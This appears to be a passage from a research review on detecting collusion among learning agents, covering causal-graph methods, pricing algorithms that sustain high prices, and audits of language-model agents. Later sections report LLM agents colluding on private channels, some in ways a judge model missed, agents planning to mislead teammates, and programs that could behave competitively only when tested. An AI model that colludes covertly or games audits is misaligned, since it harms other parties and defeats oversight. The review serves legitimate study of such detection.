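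Better play would not show that a graph was correct. Briglia and colleagues had no true graph to compare with, so when choosing settings they compared against a graph that the same algorithm had learned from a finer version of the data. They also checked how well each setting predicted rewards. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the best settings scored 0.146 for separate goals, 0.444 for flocking and 0 for the corridor. The combined score is the product of four others, so one component at zero makes the whole score zero. Even so, VDN and QMIX improved in the corridor with a graph that had scored 0.

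These graphs also can't show coordination, because the algorithm ran separately for each robot and no arrow could connect one robot's actions to another's. Briglia and colleagues suspect that this omission explains most of the failures. Including every agent would make the search much harder, because in the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of edges at the most connected variable.

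### When the confounder is a plan

Agents may also act alike because of intentions that nobody recorded. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) treat these hidden intentions as a confounder in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. They want a model that predicts how an environment responds to agents' actions, but it learns only from recordings of agents that had their own intentions. A self-driving car trained on such recordings might learn to accelerate when the car beside it moves, although the real reason to go is that the light has turned green.

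Their remedy is to add noise to the agents' behaviour. At each step, agent i acts according to

(1 − σ)πᵢ + σζ,

where πᵢ is its usual policy, ζ is a random choice of action and σ is the strength of the intervention. With σ = 0.2, an agent follows its policy in four steps out of five on average and otherwise acts at random. Each agent's noise is independent of the others', so the agents sometimes depart from their plan separately.

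Ghosh and colleagues then apply a variant of the PC algorithm designed for time series. They keep arrows from earlier steps to later ones and discard links within a single step. This assumes that physical effects take at least one step and that hidden intentions affect the next state only through the actions agents take at that moment.

The discarded links matter to someone looking for coordination, because two agents carrying out a shared plan at the same moment would be connected by such a link. A plan that lasts several steps could also produce a false arrow among the remaining links, since A's action at one step would help predict B's at the next. An investigator can avoid this error by logging which moves were random. A's random moves don't depend on any plan, so if B tends to behave differently after different random moves, A must have affected B, directly or through the surroundings.

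Across 1,240 trained models, increasing the noise σ improved both the accuracy of the graphs and the models' predictions when agents followed unfamiliar policies. Models with more accurate graphs therefore also made better predictions, but this relation disappeared among models trained at the same σ. Models without a graph did just as well when agents could see the whole state. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the state or when the layout changed, but a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none.

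The method can also miss delayed effects. In one test, a door opened three steps after an agent operated it. Searching back fewer than three steps found none of the true mechanism, while searching back three or more found about 60% of it. If B responds to A's cleaning only after apples have grown back, a search through the last few steps would miss that response too.

Adding noise requires many more runs when the group is large. Ghosh and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to 1/√(Nσⁿ), for N recorded runs, n agents and noise level σ. At σ = 0.1, moving from two agents to five requires 1,000 times as many runs to keep the same bound. Raising σ reduces the number of runs needed, but agents that mostly act at random no longer show the behaviour being studied. Ghosh and colleagues also advise against adding uniform noise outside simulations without a separate safety layer.

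### Scores for teamwork

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, turns a learned causal model into scores for teamwork. The method learns a graph from records of play and uses the model to estimate how the team would have done if some of its members had acted at random. It then gives each agent a Shapley share of the result and calculates a synergy index,

SI = [Y(all) − Σ Y(i)] / max[Y(all), Σ Y(i)],

where Y(all) is the team's score and Y(i) is the score when agent i plays normally and the rest act at random. Weinberg takes a positive index to mean that the team achieves more than the sum of its members' contributions.

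The formula doesn't measure that, because it adds up the Y(i) values without subtracting what a random team would earn. Suppose a team of three always scores 10, whatever its members do. Each Y(i) is then also 10, and the index is (10 − 30)/30, or about −0.67, which makes the agents appear to interfere with one another when they have no effect at all.

Negative scores make the problem worse. In one of Weinberg's tests, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks and lost points for collisions. Their average score was −73.4 and their index was 0.461, which the paper describes as collective performance 46% better than the sum of individual contributions. But when the team's score and the sum are both negative, the printed formula gives a positive index only if the team did worse than the sum. The agents' shares were −6.6, −9.4 and −10.5, so by the method's own measure the team would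 have done better with random agents. In a traffic-light task the index was 0.335, and all three shares were again negative.

A second measure, the coordination score, is the average correlation between the agents' actions at one step and their actions at the step before. Two agents that ignore each other and each keep repeating a different action get the maximum score of 1. The third measure, which suits the purpose better, is the mutual information between two agents' actions given their common causes in the graph. It would be zero for the two agents that followed a shared signal, provided that someone had recorded the signal and included it in the graph.

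The tests covered 90 episodes in four environments, with agents that followed greedy rules. Weinberg acknowledges that the method still needs testing on well-trained agents. Without such tests, the results can't show whether any of the three measures would distinguish agents that have learned to work together from agents whose actions happen to fit together.

### Finding policies that would adapt

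Agents can also depend on each other through the policies they settled on before the run, like the two agents that took turns at the river by watching a light. Detecting this requires experiments on the policies themselves. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for such experiments. It uses the kind of two-layer graph that Hammond and colleagues use for causal games, which has an extra node for the rule behind each variable.

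They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice decides to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the experimenter changes that probability to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn, the mouse will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

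To find the arrows, the experimenter fixes every variable and rule except one, V, then changes one of the fixed ones, W. If V's distribution changes, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. This method follows directly from the meaning of a causal arrow, and it works even when two policies depend on each other. But it can take many experiments: with ten variables that each have two values, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 settings of the remaining eight, or up to 23,040 comparisons. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist. The agents also have to relearn after every change to a rule.

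Further experiments reveal what an agent is trying to achieve. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

For the pair that watched the light, letting B learn again with an A that always harvests would add an arrow from A's policy to B's. Forcing A's action during a run didn't reveal this dependence.

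The procedure can also separate direct from indirect dependence. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If the effects of actions change, the critic's rule changes and the actor's changes with it. When the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor's stays the same, so the actor was responding only to the critic. The procedure identifies both as agents, each with its own goal. Treating the critic as the only agent would lead to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

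Kenton and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that their method recovers the correct graph. Every agent must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way. The experimenter must be able to set any rule at will, and only decisions may adapt for the sake of their consequences. Decisions by different agents must be separable in the graph. If these conditions fail, the method may identify agents where there are none. Training can break these conditions because two runs can end in different policies by chance. An experimenter who retrained B only once after changing A's policy could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of A.

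By this definition, a trained network with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it can no longer adapt. The agent is the network together with its training process. An arrow between two policies therefore concerns how the agents came to behave as they do, and may not reflect any interaction between them during a run.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result depends on how the experimenter draws the graph. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent if the graph includes nodes for the rules and finds none if it doesn't, though both graphs describe essentially the same situation. The paper also criticises the method for giving a yes-or-no answer where a degree would be more appropriate. Arrows between policies have the same problem. In Cleanup, an agent that adapts when A stops cleaning would get an arrow from A whether it had learned to share the work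 or only to look for apples elsewhere.

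## Testing whether pricing algorithms collude

Firms may raise their prices together because their costs have risen. To rule this out, economists let pricing programs compete in simulated markets where costs and demand never change. The programs often still settle on high prices. They may have learned to collude, or each may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn it more.

### A market with two sellers

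Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and both set their prices at the same moment in every period. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells

q = exp((2 − p)/0.25) / [1 + exp((2 − p)/0.25) + exp((2 − r)/0.25)]

and earns (p − 1)q. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

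If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium would be for both to charge about 1.473 and earn 0.223 each. This is the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 and earn 0.338 on each. The profit index shows where a firm's average profit π lies between the competitive profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M:

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N).

A firm that earns 0.32 per period, for example, has an index of about 0.85.

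Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Its program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the two firms might have charged in the last period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it can charge next. Each entry, Q, estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row).

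The learning rate α sets how fast the programs discount old experience, and δ, here 0.95, sets how much the next period's profit counts compared with this one's. The programs choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time. They have no instructions to collude and can't send messages.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. Sessions with mid-range settings took 850,000 periods on average. The average profit index was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

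A high index does not by itself show collusion. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) point out in *Artificial Collusion* that two programs always charging the monopoly price would score 1, even though neither would react if the other undercut it.

### The forced price cut

Many economists hold that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. To test for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue with the strategies they had learned.

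When both firms had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own price by about 13%, to 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the firm that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Undercutting raises a seller's profit in the period when it happens, so a seller that understands its market will hold back only if it expects to lose more later. The rival's price cut causes that later loss. The gradual return to earlier prices is also consistent with punishment, because programs that punished forever would have become stuck in a price war as soon as one of them experimented. After small forced cuts, both firms then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system returning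 mechanically to its earlier prices would be unlikely to do this.

They also tested programs that had less incentive or less ability to punish. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the index fell to 16%. Programs without memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would produce.

Costs and demand stayed the same throughout, so the forced cut shows that one firm's price depends on the other's. It is harder to establish whether the response protects the high price.

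### Responses that only look like punishment

Den Boer and colleagues built a counterexample in which each firm can charge only the monopoly price ("high") or the competitive price ("low"). The table gives the profits, with firm A's first.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| A charges low | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

Firms A and B both start at the high price and charge the low price only if, in the previous period, A's price was low and B's was high. If someone forces A to cut its price, A gains 0.030 in that period. Both firms then charge the low price for one period, in which A earns 0.115 less than usual, and return to the high price. This looks like punishment and forgiveness, but neither firm responds to a cut by B, so B could undercut A forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. A separate test that forced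 B to cut would have revealed this weakness.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price rise, like a price cut, sets off a price war. A human cartel would be unlikely to punish a member for raising its price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that this is still genuine collusion, since some textbook punishment strategies react to any departure from the agreed price. They concede that it is puzzling that programs learn such strategies by trial and error.

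Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of pricing programs, then tested the trained programs with learning switched off. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, similar to the original result. When they forced one firm up to the monopoly price, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average.

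In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible starting points. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as pivotal evidence against a punishment scheme, because the firms would return no matter what had disturbed them. But a forgiving punishment scheme would do the same. One example is win-stay, lose-shift, which in the two-price game means charging the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. Two firms that follow it return to the high price from any starting point within two periods, and with δ at 0.95 neither can gain by undercutting.

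Their other results are harder to reconcile with deterrence. They calculated that the most profitable long-run plan against each trained rival would raise discounted profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained under conditions closer to the original ones, the gain was still 10.4%. They also tested each program against an opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it.

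The original experiment suggested that the programs could gain very little by changing strategy. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, and that the programs gave up only 0.2% of the available profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure covers only a single departure from the usual price, after which the program returns to its old strategy. But Calvano and colleagues describe their calculation as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, which would include longer plans. Running the same calculation on both sets of trained programs should resolve the disagreement.

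Swapping partners gave a clearer result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's index, which is like Δ but based on prices, fell from 0.669 for programs that had trained together to 0.134 for programs from different runs. It fell just as far when the two programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so different target prices don't explain the drop. High prices in these markets therefore depend on a convention the programs learned by training together. Calvano and colleagues had also seen a sharp drop after swapping partners, but they let the programs keep learning, and the new pairs partly recovered after tens of thousands of periods.

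### Two learners that tested low prices together

Programs can also reach high prices without being able to punish each other. Suppose A and B face the profits in the table above, but neither sees or remembers the other's price. Each tries both prices once, in an order decided by a coin toss, and from then on charges whichever has earned the higher average profit.

| | Both try low in the same period | One tries low while the other tries high |
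|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit from its low-price test | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Each firm's profit from its high-price test | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Price that both then keep | High | Low |

Half of all such pairs end up at the monopoly price. Each of these firms estimates that a low price earns 0.223, but that is the profit when the rival's price is low too. Neither has ever undercut the other, so neither has learned that doing so would earn 0.368.

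Forcing A to cut its price distinguishes this pair from one that punishes price cuts. With learning switched off, B keeps charging the high price and A's cut raises its profit. With learning on, four cuts would be enough to make A switch to the low price if B kept its price high throughout, because A's average profit at the low price would be (0.223 + 4 × 0.368)/5 ≈ 0.339.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, show that a more sophisticated learner can fall into the same trap. Their programs use the upper confidence bound rule. In period t, the basic version of this rule gives each price the score

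average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried the price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term makes the program return to prices it has rarely tried.

In the two-price game without random variation in demand, both firms have identical records after two periods, so they make identical choices from then on and always test the low price together. Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the first two tests were mismatched, because the later joint tests outweigh them.

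Random variation in demand can break the pattern by giving the firms different records. Hansen and colleagues simulated 2 million periods of a market with 91 prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of profits relative to the random variation.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs in which the two firms' prices differed by less than a cent |
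|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

When the firms instead chose a random price in 1% of periods, the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. These independent experiments let each firm discover that undercutting is profitable.

Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the prices of 830 products on Amazon. Among products with the steadiest demand, the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices, as their explanation predicts. However, they could not observe the sellers' algorithms or costs, and they used the number of new reviews to estimate demand. A shared supplier could also make two sellers' prices move together.

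### Other ways of failing to learn

Even random experiments don't always prevent the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied simple learners that sometimes choose at random and update only their estimate for the action they just took. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-price game.

While both firms charge the high price, each occasionally tests the low price alone. These tests raise a firm's estimate of what the low price earns until it switches. Its rival's profits then fall sharply, so the rival soon switches too. Each firm now earns 0.223 and quickly lowers its estimate for the low price, because it charges that price nearly every period. The firms rarely test the high price, so their estimates for it stay close to what it earned when both charged it. Both soon return to the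 high price, and the cycle repeats.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It involves no threats, and it disappears if the programs update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. That requires information about what each program would have earned at the prices it didn't charge.

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, attributes the high prices to the early stage of training, when all the programs experiment at once. Each program learns which prices do well against a rival that is choosing at random, and what it learned persists after the experiments end. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best reply to a rival choosing at random among the 15 prices is 1.583, well above the competitive price of 1.473.

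Lambin also reports that programs without memory reach prices above the competitive level in the original market, and concludes that something other than punishment keeps prices high. If the result is correct, it is strong evidence for that conclusion, because a program can't punish a price cut it can't remember. But it conflicts with the results of Calvano and colleagues, who found that such programs priced almost competitively.

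Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found the same kind of problem among programs that traded electricity stored in batteries. They attribute the seemingly collusive outcome to incomplete exploration rather than sophisticated strategy, and suggest that a regulator could correct it by intervening while the programs learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves more generally that Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices once their experiments end, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices.

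### The case for real collusion

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues accept that learning failures can produce high prices, but argue that their programs are different. They compared two ways of exploring in a market where the two products are identical. Some programs began with estimates that were far too high and tried new prices only as these fell. They ended with high prices even when they had no memory or gave future profits little weight (a low δ). Other programs experimented at random, as in the original study. Without memory, these nearly always settled on the lowest price above cost. With memory, their prices rose only as δ increased, and a forced price cut led to punishment.

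Learning failure may explain many high prices, but it is a poor explanation for all of them. Den Boer and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of programs in the two-price game and found that about 43% reached an equilibrium with a punishment strategy, usually win-stay, lose-shift. Another 53% ended with strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both firms still charged the high price about 75% of the time. When the programs stopped experimenting 100 times sooner, only 1% reached a punishment equilibrium, so more exploration can lead to more genuine collusion.

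Other kinds of program have also learned to punish. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that its most successful programs adopted win-stay, lose-shift. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), neural-network programs also raised prices and behaved in a way consistent with rewards and punishments.

The two sides make opposite predictions about better algorithms. *Collusion by mistake* (Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov) found that some more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones, which suggests that progress could bring prices down. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a more advanced method that can set any price, not just one from a list. It could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable. In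 the rest, undercutting typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent, so a smarter rival could gain little from a single cut.

Another reply is that the cause of high prices doesn't matter to customers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that harm "comes from supra-competitive prices, not the policy functions that produce those prices". This is a good reason to monitor prices whatever their cause, but the right remedy still depends on the cause. Making programs experiment independently should help if they have never learned that undercutting is profitable. It would help much less if they have learned this and also that their rivals will retaliate.

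### Language models as price setters

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices. The models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices were. The researchers also found that concern about price wars contributed to the result.

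These agents don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error, because they start with knowledge of business and pricing from their training. That knowledge weakens the explanation that they never discovered undercutting. If both sellers use the same model, it is also a common cause of their behavior. An investigator could force one seller to cut its price and see whether the other responds, then repeat the test with a different model in one of the roles. If an agent's notes mention a price war, the investigator could remove that passage and see whether the agent begins to undercut.

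### Audits that use market data

A regulator usually can't force a firm's software to cut its price or swap its competitors, but it can compare markets. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of German petrol stations found that margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. This result makes it unlikely that the software only helped each station judge demand better, but it doesn't show whether the programs punished each other or failed to learn.

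Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit based on a single seller's own records. It measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. For a seller with unit cost c, the average regret over T periods is

max over f of (1/T) Σₜ {[f(pₜ) − c] xₜ(f(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)}.

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in period t, f is a rule that replaces each price with another, and xₜ(p) is what the seller would have sold at price p, given what its rivals charged in that period. In the two-price game, a seller that always charges the high price against a rival that does the same has a regret of 0.368 − 0.338 = 0.030 per period.

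The records contain only the sales at prices the seller charged. The seller's program therefore has to vary its prices at random and record the probability of each one. A sale at a price chosen with probability 0.1 then counts ten times, which makes up for how rarely that price appears.

The regulator doesn't know the seller's cost either, so a seller passes if its regret is low for some plausible cost. This is a serious weakness because a seller can pass while charging the full monopoly price. In the market used by Calvano and colleagues, the true cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 1.925. If the cost were 1.53, charging 1.925 would be the best reply to a rival that charges the same, so a regulator who can't rule out that cost would have to pass the seller. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), which relaxes the requirement to randomise over every price, likewise found that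 a regulator with very limited knowledge of costs may miss prices above the competitive level.

The audit handles common causes well. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district that all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher. Their prices move together, but each hotel is making the best use of what it knows, so its regret is low.

A seller that fails the audit has not necessarily coordinated with anyone. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so it ignores any retaliation to a lower price. Sellers that keep their prices high to avoid retaliation have high regret, but so do the two learners that happened to test low prices together. The audit can show that a seller's prices are not competitive, but it can't show why.

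Inspecting a pricing program may not reveal whether it colludes. A regulator might check whether the program uses competitors' past prices, but *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can learn to sustain high prices without using them. Such a program punishes itself after cutting its price. Hartline and colleagues add that a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, and that tests with artificial data may miss the conditions in which it colludes. A firm could also design its program to price competitively only during tests, as Volkswagen designed its cars to limit emissions only during tests.

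### Parallel prices and agreements

Liability for price fixing under US antitrust law generally depends on whether firms agreed to fix prices, not on whether their prices are high or whether they would punish a price cut. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by recognising their shared interests, as "not in itself unlawful". According to Hartline and colleagues, courts will infer a conspiracy from parallel conduct only if additional evidence tends to exclude independent action.

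One reason is that a remedy is hard to design. Stephen Breyer wrote as an appeals court judge in 1988 that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A successful forced-cut test would therefore not be enough to prove an illegal agreement, because it shows only that one firm reacts to another.

Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people don't apply to algorithms, and that existing law can cover algorithmic collusion. A court could order a firm to change what its software takes into account, but it can't order a manager to forget what a rival charges. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) raises the question of whether regulators should restrict which pricing algorithms firms use, and how they would enforce the restrictions.

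Antitrust law can cover more cases when competitors share a pricing service, because contracts and data transfers can show a link between them that prices alone do not. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' confidential data when calculating rents, and to train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old.

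A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The law also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust law, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. The plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy.

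## Testing whether language-model agents collude

Pricing programs leave only prices behind, but language-model agents also leave messages and stated reasons. This text alone can't show whether the agents colluded, because they may plan a scheme and never carry it out, or gain at others' expense without writing anything suspicious. An auditor therefore has to measure what the agents did separately from what they wrote.

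Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to test whether language-model agents collude. It gives teams of agents cooperative tasks in which a formula scores every possible combination of their choices, so an auditor can calculate how one agent would have done with a different choice without rerunning the task.

### Three tasks and two measures

The agents exchange messages for several rounds before they act. There are three settings:

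- In *Jira*, named after a program for tracking software work, each agent claims one task or none. The team earns points for the number and priority of the tasks claimed. It loses points for duplicate claims and for the cost of the work, which is lower when an agent has the right skills.
- In *Hospital*, departments schedule patients and another agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. A patient who completes treatment earns the team 1,000 points minus the hours taken. Each step left unscheduled costs 500, and each step scheduled without enough supplies costs 300.
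- In *Meeting*, agents with private commitments choose times that let as many of them as possible attend.

Let F(x) be the team's score for the combination of choices x, and x* the best combination. A group S of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if its choices leave the team at least Δ short of the best score:

F(x*) − F(x_S, x̄₋S) ≥ Δ,

where x̄₋S stands for the other agents' baseline choices. In practice, Nakamura and colleagues treat the result of normal play as x*. Like the definition of weak collusion, this one requires no link between the members of the group, so two agents that are simply bad at the task could meet it.

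A second measure, coalition advantage, compares the group with everyone else. If rᵢ is the part of the score credited to agent i, the agent's regret is what it could have gained by changing only its own choice:

δᵢ = max over xᵢ′ of rᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x).

Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive value means the group's members came closer, on average, to their best available choices than the others did.

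To measure collusion in the messages, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate them from 0 to 5. They averaged its ratings over three versions of the question.

### Collusion in words and in actions

In the main test, six agents played Jira. All of them used a shared channel, and in some games two of them also had a private one. The agents' instructions stayed the same and did not mention collusion. Nakamura and colleagues tested six models and sorted them by which measure rose when two agents had the private channel.

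| Category | Judge's rating of the messages | Coalition advantage | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct collusion | Rises | Rises | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini |
| Attempted collusion | Rises | Does not rise | Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Hidden collusion | Does not rise | Rises | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the pair's coalition advantage rose when the researchers added the private channel, but the judge detected no collusion in the messages. A later version of the study tested nineteen models and concluded that most tend to collude when given a private channel.

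By contrast, one of the Kimi K2 Instruct agents used the private channel to plan to claim a task publicly so that another agent would give it up, but the pair's coalition advantage didn't rise. The researchers let the pair act first to check whether the other agents had been taking the best tasks before them. This made no significant difference, so the pair had better choices available and didn't take them.

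Telling agents to deceive others didn't necessarily help them either. Kimi K2 Instruct pairs gained more from a plain instruction to maximise their joint reward than from one that also encouraged manipulation. In Hospital, the researchers gave coalitions explicit goals. Coalitions that included the provisioner reliably achieved them because it controlled the supplies, while coalitions of departments alone often failed. In Meeting, belief in false claims about one agent's availability rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents spreading them, but the team's score changed less.

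The three categories should be interpreted cautiously because the comparison of models used only ten random seeds. If each measure were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, and any rise counted, three in four models would be placed in one of the three categories.

The judge may also have reacted to the private channel itself. One version of its scale lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, and agents on a private channel are secretive whatever they discuss. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of "unprompted" collusion in which an agent claims a high-priority poster task and suggests that the pair avoid duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. Showing the judge the same messages labelled as public would reveal how much the channel affects its ratings.

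### Gaining an advantage without colluding

Coalition advantage can rise even if nobody is harmed. Suppose six agents are split into three pairs, and the two agents in each pair have similar skills and claim the same task half the time. An agent earns 10 points for a task it has to itself and 4 for one it shares, and a free task is always available. An agent's regret is therefore 6 when it shares a task, and 3 on average.

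If agents A and B now get a private channel and use it to avoid claiming the same task, their regret falls to zero while the others' stays at 3, so their coalition advantage rises from 0 to 3. A and B have coordinated but not colluded, because the others still earn 7 points each on average and the team's total rises from 42 to 48.

Coalition advantage can also miss collusion. Suppose one task is worth 10 points and another is worth 4, and two agents who choose the same task earn nothing. A lies to C about the tasks, and C takes the 4-point task while A takes the 10-point one. C would earn nothing by switching to A's task, so C's regret is zero, and so is A's. Coalition advantage is therefore zero, even though C may have lost 6 points because of the lie. More generally, it is zero at every Nash equilibrium, however unfairly the agents divide the rewards.

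Both problems arise because regret compares an agent's reward with what its other options would have earned in the same game. An auditor looking for harm should also compare the outsiders' rewards with what they earned when the pair had no private channel. The team's total reward can miss the harm, because a pair can take rewards from others without changing the total.

Coalition advantage can rise without any coordination if the pair was lucky or if an extra round of writing helped each member think. To account for luck, the auditor can calculate the advantage of all 15 possible pairs of the six agents in games without a private channel. These values average exactly zero, and their spread shows how large an advantage luck can produce.

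To test whether the messages mattered, the auditor can let A and B write on the private channel but never deliver what they write. If their advantage stays just as large, it didn't come from exchanging messages. If it disappears, the exchange helped them, and the auditor can check the outsiders' rewards to see whether it harmed anyone else.

### Agents with the same instructions or the same feed

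Agents can also act alike without a private channel. Shared weights can cause this, and so can shared feedback, as in Riedl's guessing game. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of a shared input. Nine agents each chose which service to send a request to, and at most eight requests could succeed. In some groups, every agent's prompt contained the same number, while in others the numbers differed.

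Both conditions used exactly the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. For two models, agents chose each service about as often in one condition as in the other, yet the groups' results differed markedly. Groups did better when their members received different numbers.

For example, suppose an agent chooses service A if its number is even and service B if it is odd. Nine agents with the same number all choose the same service, while nine with different numbers spread out. Each agent chooses A half the time in either case, so the difference is visible only in the group's choices.

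The same question arises when agents have a common goal. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated a political influence campaign on a social network of 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Campaign agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag, and the rest acted as ordinary users. The researchers ran three versions of the campaign, ten times each. In the first, campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also discussed strategy every five steps.

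| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy discussed | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to the agent's own group | 83% | 96% | 95% | 68–75% |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in the posts that two agents re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

In the last two rows, most of the difference between campaign agents and ordinary users was already present when campaign agents knew only their goal. In the first row, by contrast, campaign agents favoured their own group by only 8 percentage points more than ordinary users did at that stage, and by about 27 points more once they knew their teammates. Shared instructions could explain why the campaign agents' posts were similar. Re-sharing depends on what others have posted, but it doesn't require a plan. Only campaign agents knew the hashtag at first, so any agent looking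 for posts that promoted it would have found its teammates' posts.

Ordinary users are a poor baseline for behavior without coordination here because they had no common goal and belonged to two opposing political camps. A better baseline would come from comparing the posts of campaign agents in different simulations, who had the same goal but never saw one another's posts. If those posts were also about 0.86 similar, the shared instructions would be enough to explain the similarity.

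Orlando and colleagues conclude that just telling agents who their teammates are can produce nearly as much coordination as letting them discuss strategy. But the prompt that named the teammates also included an order to coordinate with them and the words "coordination is not optional". That order may have caused some or all of the rise from 83% to 96%. Testing this would require a prompt that includes the names but not the order.

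The increase in the similarity of posts from 0.86 to 0.87 is also less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The test compared all pairs of posts, but the pairs are not independent, because each post belongs to many pairs and agents in the same simulation influence each other. Each version had only ten independent simulations.

### Agents or their owners?

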